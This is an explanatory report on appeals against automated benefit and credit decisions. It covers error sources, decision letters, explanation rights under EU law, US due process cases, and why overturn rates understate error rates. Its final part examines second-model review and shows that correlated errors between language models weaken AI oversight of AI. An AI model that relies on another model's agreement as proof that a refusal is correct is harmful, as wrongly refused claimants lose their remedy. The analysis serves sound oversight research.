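# Appeals against automated decisions in public administration: review by a second model, by officials, by tribunals and by courts

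## What an automated decision is, how it goes wrong and who can review it

Public agencies decide very large numbers of individual claims, such as who receives unemployment benefit, how much home care an older person gets and whether an applicant may have a visa. Agencies in the United States decide more cases each year than all the federal courts combined (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*). Software now does part of this work. An automated decision is an administrative decision that software makes, or one whose content software sets and the official who signs it cannot in practice change.

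Someone who thinks an automated decision is wrong can usually ask the agency to look again, then appeal to a tribunal, and after that go to court. An agency can also have an AI model re-examine refused claims before any official does. How useful each stage is depends on the mistake, because the reviewer must be able to detect it and have the power to correct it.

Officials make many mistakes when they decide cases without software. Magesh and colleagues cite estimates that 44% of food stamp refusals in the United States are incorrect, and that error rates in the Department of Labor's workers' compensation system are between 20% and 40%. These figures are the realistic baseline for judging an automated system and the appeals against it.

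### Three kinds of system

The oldest and simplest systems run on fixed rules. Programmers turn a statute or policy into conditions and formulas, and the software applies them to each case. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian agencies, gives the example of a program that calculates a rate of payment from a formula in legislation. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission to an Australian Senate committee, imagine a benefit open to everyone listed as a citizen in a certain database. A program would make the same check as a clerk, but faster. If the law also requires that the citizen would otherwise be at risk of poverty, a lookup is no longer enough, because somebody has to make a judgement about the person's future.

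Other systems compare a person with data about other people and return a score or a category. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, assumes that someone who resembles a group of past borrowers will behave as they did. When a woman who could not get a loan asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it explained the method in broad terms but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. A reviewer who receives only the score is in much the same position. Needs assessments in Australian disability and aged care raise a related difficulty, because an assessor enters answers from an interview and the software returns a level of support.

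Language models, the newest kind of system, read and write free text. Magesh and colleagues worked with the US Department of Labor and the state of Colorado to build a tool that uses one for unemployment claims. It reads the worker's and employer's written accounts of how the job ended, suggests points to clarify, and drafts questions to both sides. An official edits the questions and decides the claim. A system that also drafted refusals would automate more of the process. The team used a small model that anyone can download, because the claims data had to stay on the state's own computers. Other agencies will face the same constraint, so the model that reads a claimant's file may be much weaker than the best on the market.

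### When a signed decision is still automated

Most of these systems put an official between the claim and the decision letter, and it matters how much that official can change. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator on automated decision-making (ADM), describes what "meaningful" human involvement requires. The official must review the case before the decision takes effect, consider the data behind it, understand the system's limits, and have the authority and discretion to change the result. Entering the data or designing the system is not enough, and neither are spot checks, because they leave some people's cases unexamined. A right of appeal is not enough either. The regulator treats a bank's decision on a credit limit as automated if staff look at it only after the customer objects.

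Data protection law defines a decision more narrowly than administrative law needs to. According to the regulator, a program that only applies a simple rule set by a person beforehand, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, may not be making a "decision". But a claimant who loses a benefit because of a badly coded rule still needs a remedy.

In a case before the European Union's highest court (CJEU, 2023), SCHUFA had calculated a credit score and a bank had formally refused the loan. Because a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, the court held that producing the score was itself the automated decision. The case concerned private credit, but the reasoning would also fit a public agency that buys scores from a contractor and has an official sign the decision letters.

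Under Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, job seekers who repeatedly miss compulsory appointments or other tasks can lose their payments. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes how the last stage worked. An official considered whether the job seeker had a reasonable excuse. If the official found none and recorded the failure, the software cancelled the payment at once, without anyone judging whether it should be cancelled. According to Brennan and colleagues, under the assessment model that Australia's disability scheme announced in 2025, staff would interview the claimant but could not amend the software's plan. They could only request a new assessment with different inputs. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that assessors in Australian aged care also have no authority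 to replace the software's result.

Australian social security law lets a department's head arrange for computer programs to make decisions and treats those decisions as the head's own, so a decision that no human has looked at still has a legal author and can be appealed. The outcome was different for a Mr Pintarich, who in December 2014 received a computer-generated letter from the tax office, with a deputy commissioner's name printed at the foot. The letter appeared to accept a lump sum in settlement of his debt, including interest, but the office later took a different view of the interest. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) recounts that the first judge held that the letter recorded no decision, because neither it nor the circumstances showed that an authorised official had deliberated. A majority on appeal agreed in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich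 v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). On that reasoning, a person can receive a letter that looks final but contains no decision they can rely on or appeal against.

### Four sources of error

Software can apply the right rule correctly to the wrong facts, for example when a document goes missing or a wage record belongs to somebody else with the same name. Australian agencies must take reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate, up to date and complete. The Commonwealth Ombudsman acknowledges in the guide that this is hard for systems that collect large amounts of data from many places, with limited opportunity to check it.

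Software can also misread a file that is complete and correct. Magesh and colleagues cite a study which found that AI-written medical notes were longer and often of higher quality, but prone to factual errors. A false sentence is hard for a reviewer to notice in a thorough, fluent note. A classification system misreads a file when it puts a person in the wrong class. In 2013 Michigan introduced a model to identify fraudulent unemployment claims. It led to false accusations against more than 20,000 people, some of whom faced fines as high as $100,000.

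A rule in the software may differ from the law, either from the start or because the law has changed. Until April 2022, the Australian statute on job seekers' payments provided that the department "must" reduce or cancel a payment after persistent failures without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", which obliged officials to consider whether cancellation was appropriate for each person. Nobody updated the software, which kept cancelling payments until July 2024. In that time, 964 people lost their income support. The department's policy staff had assumed that its lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers had assumed that the policy staff understood the amendment. The agencies' quality checks did not find the error. The Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that the cancellations were unlawful.

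Finally, a lawful rule may not fit the person's circumstances. The same Australian scheme shows how close this problem is to the previous one. To explain the amendment, the government gave the example of a job seeker who misses a morning appointment and turns up later the same day. If that failure triggered cancellation and the official accepted no excuse, the penalty was harsh but lawful in March 2022 and unlawful by May, although the code had not changed.

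Legislators write discretion into statutes for cases like this one, but people disagree about how far software can exercise it. Brennan and colleagues rightly argue that fixed rules flatten people into categories and miss unusual circumstances. Their further claim, that even sophisticated AI systems are rarely capable of a nuanced assessment of an individual, is harder to accept as a general claim. In the Colorado trial, quality reviewers who did not know the origin of the questions preferred the model's own draft questions to those officials had originally sent in 54% of 90 comparisons, and preferred the officials' questions in 31%. The sample was small, the difference was not statistically significant, and drafting questions about a claim is easier than judging it. Still, the result gives some reason to test the claim instead of assuming it. The separate legal objection to automating a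 discretion does not depend on how good the model is. According to the Ombudsman's guide, Australian courts have yet to settle whether an official must exercise every discretion in person.

### Internal review, tribunals and courts

Internal review is reconsideration by the agency that made the decision, usually by a different official. An appeal to a tribunal is normally a merits review, in which the tribunal determines the right decision and can substitute it for the original. In judicial review, a court examines whether the decision was lawful, but usually not whether it was the best decision. A court that finds a decision unlawful will generally set it aside and send the case back to the agency to decide again (called remittal, or remand in the United States). Individual statutes depart from this usual arrangement.

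| Stage | Who decides | New evidence | Power over the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review | An official of the same agency | Usually allowed | Can usually substitute a new decision, if the official has power to override the software |
| Tribunal | An independent member or panel; in the United States often an administrative law judge | Usually allowed, sometimes only about the claimant's situation at the date of the decision | Can usually substitute a new decision or remit |
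| Court | A judge | Usually confined to the material the agency or tribunal had | Usually sets aside and remits |

Remittal can leave a claimant waiting months longer than substitution, and when software made the decision, it can also send the case back to the source of the mistake. Brennan and colleagues understand that planned rules for Australia's disability scheme would let the tribunal order a new assessment but not vary a person's support plan. The tool that produced the disputed plan would then generate its replacement. Their submission opposes the government's bill, and the rules it describes are proposals, but the same problem arises wherever a case returns to an unchanged system.

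The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) advises officials who commission Australian legislation to consider whether, when an official replaces a computer's decision, the new decision is itself open to merits review. If the statute leaves this unclear, a claimant who wins a partial correction inside the agency may have to argue about whether a tribunal can hear the rest.

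### The case of Ms A

Ms A, an invented claimant, applies for a disability benefit. Her specialist writes a letter about how severely her condition limits her, but the letter never reaches her file. The software finds no medical evidence of a serious limitation, and the agency refuses the claim.

A second model that receives the same file will not see the letter either. At best it can detect that a document is missing, for instance because the claim form names a specialist and the file contains no report from one. That helps only if the agency has arranged for somebody to request the document. An official on internal review can telephone Ms A or the clinic, and will have the letter if she encloses a copy. A tribunal can also accept the letter and question her about it. In court the letter will usually come too late, unless she can show that the agency received it and lost it, or had a legal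 duty to look for it. Ms A is best placed to notice that the letter is missing, provided that the refusal lists the documents the agency considered.

Suppose instead that the letter is in the file, so every reviewer has the evidence. The specialist wrote that Ms A cannot walk 50 metres without severe pain, but the software's summary says that she can walk 50 metres. A second model may read the sentence correctly or make the same mistake. How often it repeats the first model's mistakes depends on their error correlation, a number no greater than 1 that measures how far two decision-makers err on the same cases. An official should catch the mistake if they open the letter, but probably won't if they rely on the summary. A tribunal that reads the letter and hears Ms A describe the walk to her bus stop has two chances to find it. A judge may treat such a plain misstatement as a legal error, but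 will usually leave others to weigh the medical evidence.

The software might instead read the letter correctly but apply the wrong test. The statute covers disabilities that are likely to last twelve months, but the code requires that they have already lasted twelve, and Ms A fell ill eight months ago. A second model or an official working from the agency's rulebook will confirm the refusal. Either could find the error by checking the statute, but the Australian cancellations continued for more than two years even though officials were involved in each one. A tribunal has to apply the statute itself and can grant the claim. A court is well placed to rule on the mistake because it is one of law, and its ruling will matter to everyone else whom the agency refused under the same code.

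In the last version the software follows the statute exactly, but the statute suits Ms A badly. It provides the benefit to people who cannot manage certain daily tasks on most days. She can manage them four days a week and cannot leave her bed on the other three. Any careful reviewer of the file can detect the problem, including a second model, which could mark the case as unusual and pass it to an official. If the statute allows payment in exceptional circumstances, an official with power to override the software can use that discretion, a tribunal can exercise it afresh, and a court can set aside a refusal in which nobody considered it. If the statute contains no such discretion, the official, the tribunal and the court must apply the same rule as the software, and only the legislature can help her.

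## From the decision letter to the appeal: reasons, deadlines and the people who never appeal

An official, a tribunal or a court can correct Ms A's refusal only if somebody brings it to them, and usually she has to do it herself. She will decide whether to appeal based largely on one letter. If the letter gives her nothing to dispute, the quality of the later reviewers makes little difference.

### What the decision letter has to contain

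The letter should state clearly that the agency has made a decision and give the date, because the time limit for appealing usually runs from that date. It should also disclose that software produced the result. A claimant who knows this can ask whether the official who signed the letter could have changed the result, and an adviser who sees several similar letters can suspect a shared fault.

Few laws require this much. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a survey of American rules on health insurers, found few federal standards specific to AI. A few states, including Utah, require insurers to tell each enrollee if they use AI to review requests for care. That is a weaker requirement than telling a patient that software refused her request. These state laws may not last, because the Trump administration has asked Congress to override state AI laws that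 it considers cumbersome.

The reasons need to be specific enough for the claimant to find the mistake. "You do not meet the medical criteria" gives Ms A nothing to check. If the letter lists the documents the agency considered, the main facts it took from each, and the section of the statute it applied, she can see that her specialist's letter is missing, or that the agency misread what the specialist wrote about her walking. An adviser can compare the twelve-month test in the decision letter with the one in the statute. If the statute allows for exceptional circumstances, the decision letter should also say whether anyone considered hers.

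She may also need the underlying data, which she can request under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) or its UK counterpart. The organisation has a month to answer, and up to two months more if the request is complex. Claimants of most UK benefits have one month from the decision to ask for internal review, although the agency can accept a late request. A claimant who requests her data on the day the letter arrives may therefore receive it after the deadline. An agency can avoid this by sending the data with the refusal, or by counting the time limit from the day it supplies the data.

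### Explaining a score

When the software applies fixed rules, the agency can name the exact condition the claimant failed. A system that calculates a score from many inputs is harder to explain. One common method is to give a counterfactual, a change to the inputs that would have produced a different result. Ms A might learn that the software would have granted her claim if her recorded walking distance had been 40 metres instead of 50.

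This points her to the entry she should dispute, but she could easily infer too much from it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) treats a refusal as a score, computed from the person's data, that falls below a threshold. A counterfactual is another set of data whose score reaches the threshold. The paper proves that a single counterfactual is uninformative about how the system behaves unless the explanation also gives a range within which the result holds. If Ms A's true walking distance is 30 metres, a complex model might refuse her again. The paper proposes adding the range in plain language. In its example, a loan applicant learns that the suggested change will work if they also increase their savings by enough and do not open a checking account.

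Lists of factors can mislead too. A popular method called SHAP divides the difference between a person's score and the average score into contributions from each input. In one of the paper's medical examples, the contribution from age appears to rise with age among similar patients. Yet raising one patient's age while leaving everything else alone lowered the predicted risk, because the contributions of other inputs changed as well. A claimant who reads that her age "counted against her" therefore cannot tell how her score would change if the agency corrected her date of birth.

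### The right to an explanation in Europe

*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) points out that three articles of the GDPR use substantively identical wording to require organisations to tell people that automated decision-making exists and give them meaningful information about its logic and consequences. Lawyers argued for years about whether this gave people a right to an explanation of an individual decision.

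The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled the point in February 2025, in a case about a phone contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian phone operator had refused a customer because of an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet. According to the court's press release on case C-203/22, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because that would not be a concise or intelligible explanation. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to explain how far different data would have changed the result, which is in effect a counterfactual.

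The ruling also limits the trade-secret defence that SCHUFA used. A company that wants to protect a secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law cannot set a general rule that excludes access whenever a trade secret is at stake. A public agency that buys its software therefore has reason to secure the right to this information in the contract.

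The GDPR's special rules on automated decisions apply only when a decision rests "solely" on automated processing. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank employee who refuses a loan on an AI system's recommendation. If the employee does more than rubber-stamp the recommendation, the rules do not apply. They therefore do not protect claimants whose cases were considered by an official who had been shown a faulty recommendation.

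Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, in the current text on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, applies when an organisation takes a decision "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. A person who considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The systems covered include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, and EU or national law can restrict it. Programs that only execute rules written by people may also fall outside the Act, because its recitals exclude them from the definition of AI.

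Article 86 does not explicitly require the explanation to be good enough to support an appeal. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the article, argues that the explanation must meet that standard. That is the sensible reading, and it matches what the court required under the GDPR.

It is less clear whether the right is already in force. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules on the listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. It did not amend Article 86, which is in a different chapter, so read literally, the right has applied since August 2026. But the postponed rules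 include the ones that classify a system as high-risk, so an agency could argue that Article 86 covers no systems until those rules apply. Neither document resolves this. Older systems may have longer, because the Act will generally cover a system in use before 2 December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly. Public authorities must bring their older systems into line by 2 August 2030 in any case.

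An agency now designing an appeal system has little reason to wait for an answer, because the GDPR may already require the explanation and claimants need it to appeal at all.

### Hearings and continued payment in the United States

American law approaches the same problem through the Constitution, which forbids the government to take a person's property without due process. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York welfare recipients challenged a procedure that let them object in writing before their payments stopped but gave them a full hearing only afterwards. The Supreme Court held that the hearing had to come first, because an eligible person whose payments stopped during the dispute might have nothing to live on. Recipients were entitled to timely notice with detailed reasons, and to a chance to present their case orally and question the witnesses against them before an impartial decision-maker.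 The Court thought written objections inadequate because many recipients could not write effectively or pay someone to write for them.

Six years later the Court declined to extend this to disability insurance. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), officials had sent George Eldridge a questionnaire, told him that they thought his disability had ended, and invited a written reply before they stopped his benefit. The Court found this sufficient, given that he could have a full hearing later and receive back payments if he won. It set out three factors for deciding how much procedure the Constitution requires:

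1. the private interest that the decision affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of that interest, and the probable value of any additional safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

On the first factor, the Court reasoned that disability insurance, unlike welfare, does not depend on financial need. The dissent replied that the Eldridges had lost their home and furniture after the payments stopped. On the second, the majority relied on the nature of the evidence, which it described as routine and unbiased reports by medical specialists. Software weakens that argument because it can summarise a reliable report wrongly. The third factor is a reason not to hold a hearing in every case, but it is only a weak objection to a better letter, because the software already stores the list of documents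 and the facts it took from them.

Both cases concerned people who were already receiving a benefit, and the Supreme Court has not settled whether first-time applicants have the same protection. When an agency is withdrawing someone's benefits, an appeal may be practical only if the payments continue. Congress later let many disability recipients keep their payments during an appeal. They ordinarily have 60 days to appeal but only 10 to ask for the payments to continue, and they may have to repay the money if they lose. If the decision letter mentions only the 60 days, some of them will miss the earlier deadline and lose their income during the appeal. The risk of having to repay will also deter people who are unsure of their case, so the letter should explain when the agency would waive repayment.

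### How few people appeal

Some of the best current figures come from Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers run publicly funded health coverage for older and disabled Americans and require advance approval for many treatments. In 2024 the insurers refused 4.1 million of 52.8 million requests, wholly or in part, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5% of those refusals, up from 7.5% in 2019, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part. That is roughly 380,000 successful appeals and 3.6 million refusals that nobody challenged. Many insurers use AI to review requests, but the figures do not show which refusals software produced.

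The *Mathews* judgment gives figures for a cash benefit, though they are very old. Claimants won 58.6% of the disability appeals that went to a hearing. Those wins amounted to only 3.3% of all refusals, which implies that about 6% of refusals reached a hearing. Including the cases that the agency reversed on internal review raised the share to 12.2%. The parties disagreed about which percentage showed how reliable the system was. The Court was wary of all of them, partly because claimants could submit new evidence on appeal.

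A doctor or hospital can appeal for a Medicare Advantage claimant and has a professional or financial reason to do so, whereas people claiming cash benefits often have no one in that position. That may help explain why appeals are more common for expensive hospital care. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) reports figures from a federal inspector general on patients who need further care after a hospital stay. The last column below is the share appealed multiplied by the share won.

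| Type of care | Refusals appealed | Appeals won | Refusals overturned, as a share of all refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| All Medicare Advantage services, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% |

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

The overturn rate is the share of reviewed decisions that the reviewer changes in the claimant's favour. By this measure, refusals of nursing care look far worse than refusals of long-term hospital care, but the last column of the table shows a much smaller difference. The nursing care refusals may well be far worse, though there are other explanations for a 95% success rate. Patients may be appealing only when their case is very strong. KFF also suggests that insurers may prefer to approve the care on appeal. If a Medicare Advantage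 insurer upholds its own refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and a loss there harms the plan's public quality rating. Other appeals succeed because they add paperwork that was missing the first time, so the original refusal may have been correct on the file as it stood.

The larger difficulty is that an overturn rate contains no information about people who did not appeal. Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 claims, 50 people appeal (5%) and 35 of them win (70%). If every other refusal was correct, the error rate among all refusals is 35 in 1,000, or 3.5%. In general,

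error rate = (share appealed × share of appeals won) + (share not appealed × error rate among those not appealed).

The last term is unknown, and it covers 950 of the 1,000 people. If 10% of the unchallenged refusals are wrong, the overall error rate is 13%. If they are wrong as often as the appealed ones, it is 70%. At 44%, the estimate for American food stamp refusals that Magesh and colleagues cite, the overall rate is about 45%. The 3.5% figure is a minimum only if every successful appeal corrected a real mistake. The reviewers may also have wrongly rejected some of the 15 appeals that failed.

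Refusals that go unchallenged may still be wrong. People with strong cases have more reason to appeal, but illness, poor literacy, an unclear letter or the lack of an adviser can stop them, and none of these makes the refusal more likely to be right. In disability benefits, the condition that entitles a person to support may also prevent them from asking for it.

For the same reason, a falling overturn rate can be good news. If the agency rewrites its letters, 200 people might appeal instead of 50. If many of the new cases are weaker and 80 succeed in total, the overturn rate drops from 70% to 40%, but more than twice as many people get their money. A manager with a target for reducing the overturn rate would then have a reason to bring back the old letters.

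Agencies should therefore publish the number of refusals, appeals and successes together. The newest American data lack some of these numbers. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that the largest Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67% of appealed standard refusals in 2025. This figure is not comparable with the earlier 80.7%, because the two analyses cover different insurers and requests. Federal rules required the insurers to publish percentages but not the number of appeals, so an insurer that reports 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none.

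### Auditing the refusals that nobody challenged

A random audit can supply the missing term, the error rate among refusals that nobody appeals. An agency with 100,000 refusals a year and the same appeal figures as before has 95,000 unchallenged refusals. If experienced officials decide a random sample of 400 of these afresh and find 60 wrong, the estimated error rate in this group is 15%, with a sampling margin of about 3.5 percentage points either way. The error rate among all refusals is then about 18%, and probably between 14% and 21%. Appeals would be correcting about 3,500 wrong refusals and missing some 14,000, so they would help only about one in five of the people wrongly refused.

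The estimate's accuracy depends on the quality of the reviews. Auditors need the original documents rather than the software's summary, and preferably should not know the first result. They also need to contact some claimants to find evidence that never reached the file.

Auditors should check each decision against the statute as well as the agency's rulebook. Quality checks alone did not expose the outdated rule behind the Australian cancellations. When the code applies the wrong test to every case of one kind, auditors can find the error in a dozen files if they sort their sample by the reason for refusal and look up the current law.

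## Does a second model catch the first model's mistakes?

In second-model review, another AI model, or a fresh run of the same one, re-examines a decided case. Auditors can decide a few hundred refusals afresh, but a language model can reread all of them, including the ones nobody challenges. The value of the review depends on how the second model handles the cases the first one got wrong. If it misreads the specialist's sentence about Ms A's walking as the first model did, she still has no benefit, and the refusal now looks better founded because two systems reached the same result.

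### The arithmetic of shared errors

Among people entitled to a benefit, p1 is the share the first model wrongly refuses, and p2 is the share the second model would wrongly refuse after reading the same files. The error correlation, ρ, is the correlation between the two models' decisions on these people, with each refusal coded as 1 and each grant as 0.

A correlation is a covariance divided by the product of two standard deviations. For columns of ones and zeros, the covariance is the share of people whom both models refuse, minus p1·p2. The standard deviations are √(p1(1−p1)) and √(p2(1−p2)). Rearranging gives:

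share whom both refuse = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1−p1)·p2(1−p2))

The first term is the overlap that two unrelated sets of mistakes would have by chance, and the second is the extra overlap that comes from the correlation. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the same formula for pairs of models that judge factual claims. The catch rate, here the share of the first model's wrong refusals that the second model would reverse, follows directly:

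catch rate = 1 − (share whom both refuse ÷ p1)

Suppose 1,000 entitled people apply and each model wrongly refuses 10% of them, so the first model makes 100 wrong refusals. If the correlation between the two models' errors (ρ) is 0, both models refuse 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the 1,000, so the second model upholds 10 of the 100 wrong refusals. If ρ is 0.25, both refuse 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.09 = 3.25%, or about 33 people, and if ρ is 0.36, both refuse 4.24%, or about 42. The table also includes one case in which the second model is more accurate than the first and one in which it is less accurate.

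| Second model's error rate (p2) | Error correlation (ρ) | Wrong refusals upheld, of 100 | Wrong refusals caught, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| 10% | 0.25 | 33 | 67 |
| 10% | 0.36 | 42 | 58 |
| 5% | 0.36 | 29 | 71 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 50 | 50 |

An agency catches more mistakes by halving the reviewer's error rate from 10% to 5% than by lowering the correlation between the two models' errors from 0.36 to 0.25. A reviewer that is wrong 20% of the time catches only half the mistakes, even at the lower correlation. No reviewer can uphold more wrong refusals than it would make itself, so one with a 5% error rate must catch at least 50 of the 100, whatever the correlation.

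When both models have the same error rate p and their errors have correlation ρ, the second upholds a share p + ρ(1−p) of the first one's mistakes. This share approaches ρ as p becomes small. If both models improve equally, they wrongly refuse fewer people, but the review does not become much better at finding the remaining mistakes. At a correlation of 0.36, a second model that is no more accurate than the first can catch at most 64% of the first model's mistakes.

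Both p2 and ρ depend on how the agency uses the second model. The correlation will probably be higher if the agency gives the second model the first model's summary instead of the specialist's letter, or shows it the refusal before it produces its own result.

### How often models fail together

The values 0.25 and 0.36 come from an experiment by Gorbett and colleagues. They had 15 models judge whether claims were true and counted how often two models accepted the same false claim. The models came from five families (groups of related models, usually from one developer). Anyone can download them, so they resemble the models an agency could run on its own computers. The five datasets covered simple facts, popular misconceptions, questions about short passages, inferences from one text to another, and film reviews. The team examined each model's yes-or-no output and also trained simple classifiers,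 called probes, to predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim was true. The average error correlation was 0.25 for the outputs and 0.36 for one type of probe when both models belonged to the same family.

On some of the datasets, agreement between two models was weak evidence that a claim was true. For a typical pair of models, between 8% and 37% of the claims that both accepted were false on three of the datasets, compared with less than 3% on the simple facts.

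Larger commercial models also tend to get the same cases wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models from nine families, including recent ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The average correlation was 0.46 on a mixture of fairly easy benchmarks and 0.38 on a harder set of questions. With a correlation of 0.46 in the worked example, the second model would uphold 51 of the 100 wrong refusals. An agency should not use either figure in its own planning, because a correlation depends on the mix of cases as well as on the models. A few cases that every model gets wrong, among many easy ones, are enough to produce a high correlation.

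Gorbett and colleagues found little benefit from choosing a second model from a different developer. Pairing different families lowered the average correlation between probes from 0.36 to 0.26, which by the formula should give about nine more corrections per 100 mistakes at error rates of 10%. But with one type of probe, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This is partly because some of the models available only for mixed pairs were less accurate than average, but the benefit was still at most about one percentage point after the team left those models out. The share varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%.

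*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports that the three pairs of models with the most similar errors each combined different developers: Anthropic with Google, OpenAI with Anthropic, and Mistral with DeepSeek. Choosing a second model from another developer therefore doesn't ensure that it will make different mistakes, and an agency that wants this has to measure how similar the errors of the particular pair are.

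### More accurate models make more similar mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 349 models to about 12,000 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard (33% expected by chance) and 42% of the time on the second (13% expected by chance). Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even after the study controlled for shared company and architecture.

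These percentages measure something slightly different from ρ. If two models both wrongly refuse an entitled person's claim, they agree on the outcome but may give different reasons. If one model refuses Ms A because she can walk 50 metres and the other because her condition is too recent, an official has good cause to open the file. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that models often give the same wrong answer, which would make this warning rarer than if their mistakes were unrelated.

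The same team ran a test closer to an agency's work, in which 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. People rated a quarter of the combinations. Typical models from different companies departed from the human ratings in similar ways, with a correlation of about 0.65. Such ratings are partly a matter of opinion, so a departure is not always a mistake. The team then simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, whereas almost everyone would have got at least one if the employers had picked applicants at random. Some of the applicants without interviews were presumably poor candidates, but those whom the first model had misjudged often fared no better with another model.

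Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They used a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy, because two very accurate models will agree on most questions by being right. Even after this correction, models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

Despite this trend, better models can leave fewer people wrongly refused. Suppose two models each wrongly refuse 10% of entitled people and their errors have a correlation of 0.25. Of 1,000 entitled people, the first model wrongly refuses 100, and about 33 remain refused after the second model's review. If later models each wrongly refuse only 2% but their errors have a correlation of 0.46, the first model wrongly refuses 20, and about 9 remain refused. Far fewer people lose their benefit, but the review catches only 53% of wrong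 refusals, down from 67%. An appeal to a person therefore becomes more important for those who are still wrongly refused.

### Adding a third model, or a ninth

If one extra model is not enough, an agency could have several vote. Kohli tested a panel of nine models from seven families on 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In two of the datasets, the task was to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A reviewer does something similar when checking whether a summary follows from a specialist's letter. The answer that counted as correct was the majority view of 100 people.

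For models with an average error correlation of ρ, a standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent votes to which k models are equivalent:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k−1)·ρ)

On the main dataset the average correlation was 0.39, so nine models were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models of this kind could not raise that number above about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best single member 71.8%. On the other two datasets, the best member beat the panel. Kohli also tried more elaborate ways of combining the votes, but none of the stable ones closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent voters would have achieved.

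Unanimous votes call for particular caution, because an agency might be tempted to treat them as final. All nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Nine independent voters with the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimous and wrong. Some items were ambiguous enough to divide the human judges, which may make the models look worse than they were. But the number of effective votes stayed low even on items where at least 80% of the judges agreed. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more similar.

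In Chen's largest test, all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%), so even a panel that large could not have corrected those errors by voting. A calculation from the average correlation between pairs of models had predicted only about 2%. An agency that tests models two at a time can therefore underestimate how many claimants every model would wrongly refuse.

### Finding errors in somebody else's work

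In most of these experiments, the models answered the same questions separately. A reviewer in an agency may instead receive a finished decision and look for faults in it. That is a different task and can be easier, just as checking a completed sudoku takes much less work than solving one.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied this kind of checking with 37 models on nine sets of problems. One model produced answers, and a checker accepted or rejected each one. The team measured how much more often accepted answers were right than answers overall. The improvement was largest when the checker came from a different model family and smallest when a model checked its own answers. Checkers were more likely to accept a wrong answer the more it resembled what they would have written.

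Lu and colleagues' results are the best evidence for using a different model, and they do not really conflict with those of Gorbett and colleagues. Both teams found that models from different families made less similar errors or were better checkers, but they disagree about how much an agency would gain. Lu and colleagues measured the accuracy of accepted answers when a model could keep trying until the checker accepted one. A benefits agency, however, has one decision to check on one file, and it needs to know how many mistakes the checker misses.

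Checking improved results most on logic and mathematics, and least where the checker needed to know the same facts as the model that had answered. If this carries over to administrative decisions, a second model should be good at spotting a miscalculated payment or an impossible date, but less useful when the first model did not know what a rare diagnosis implies.

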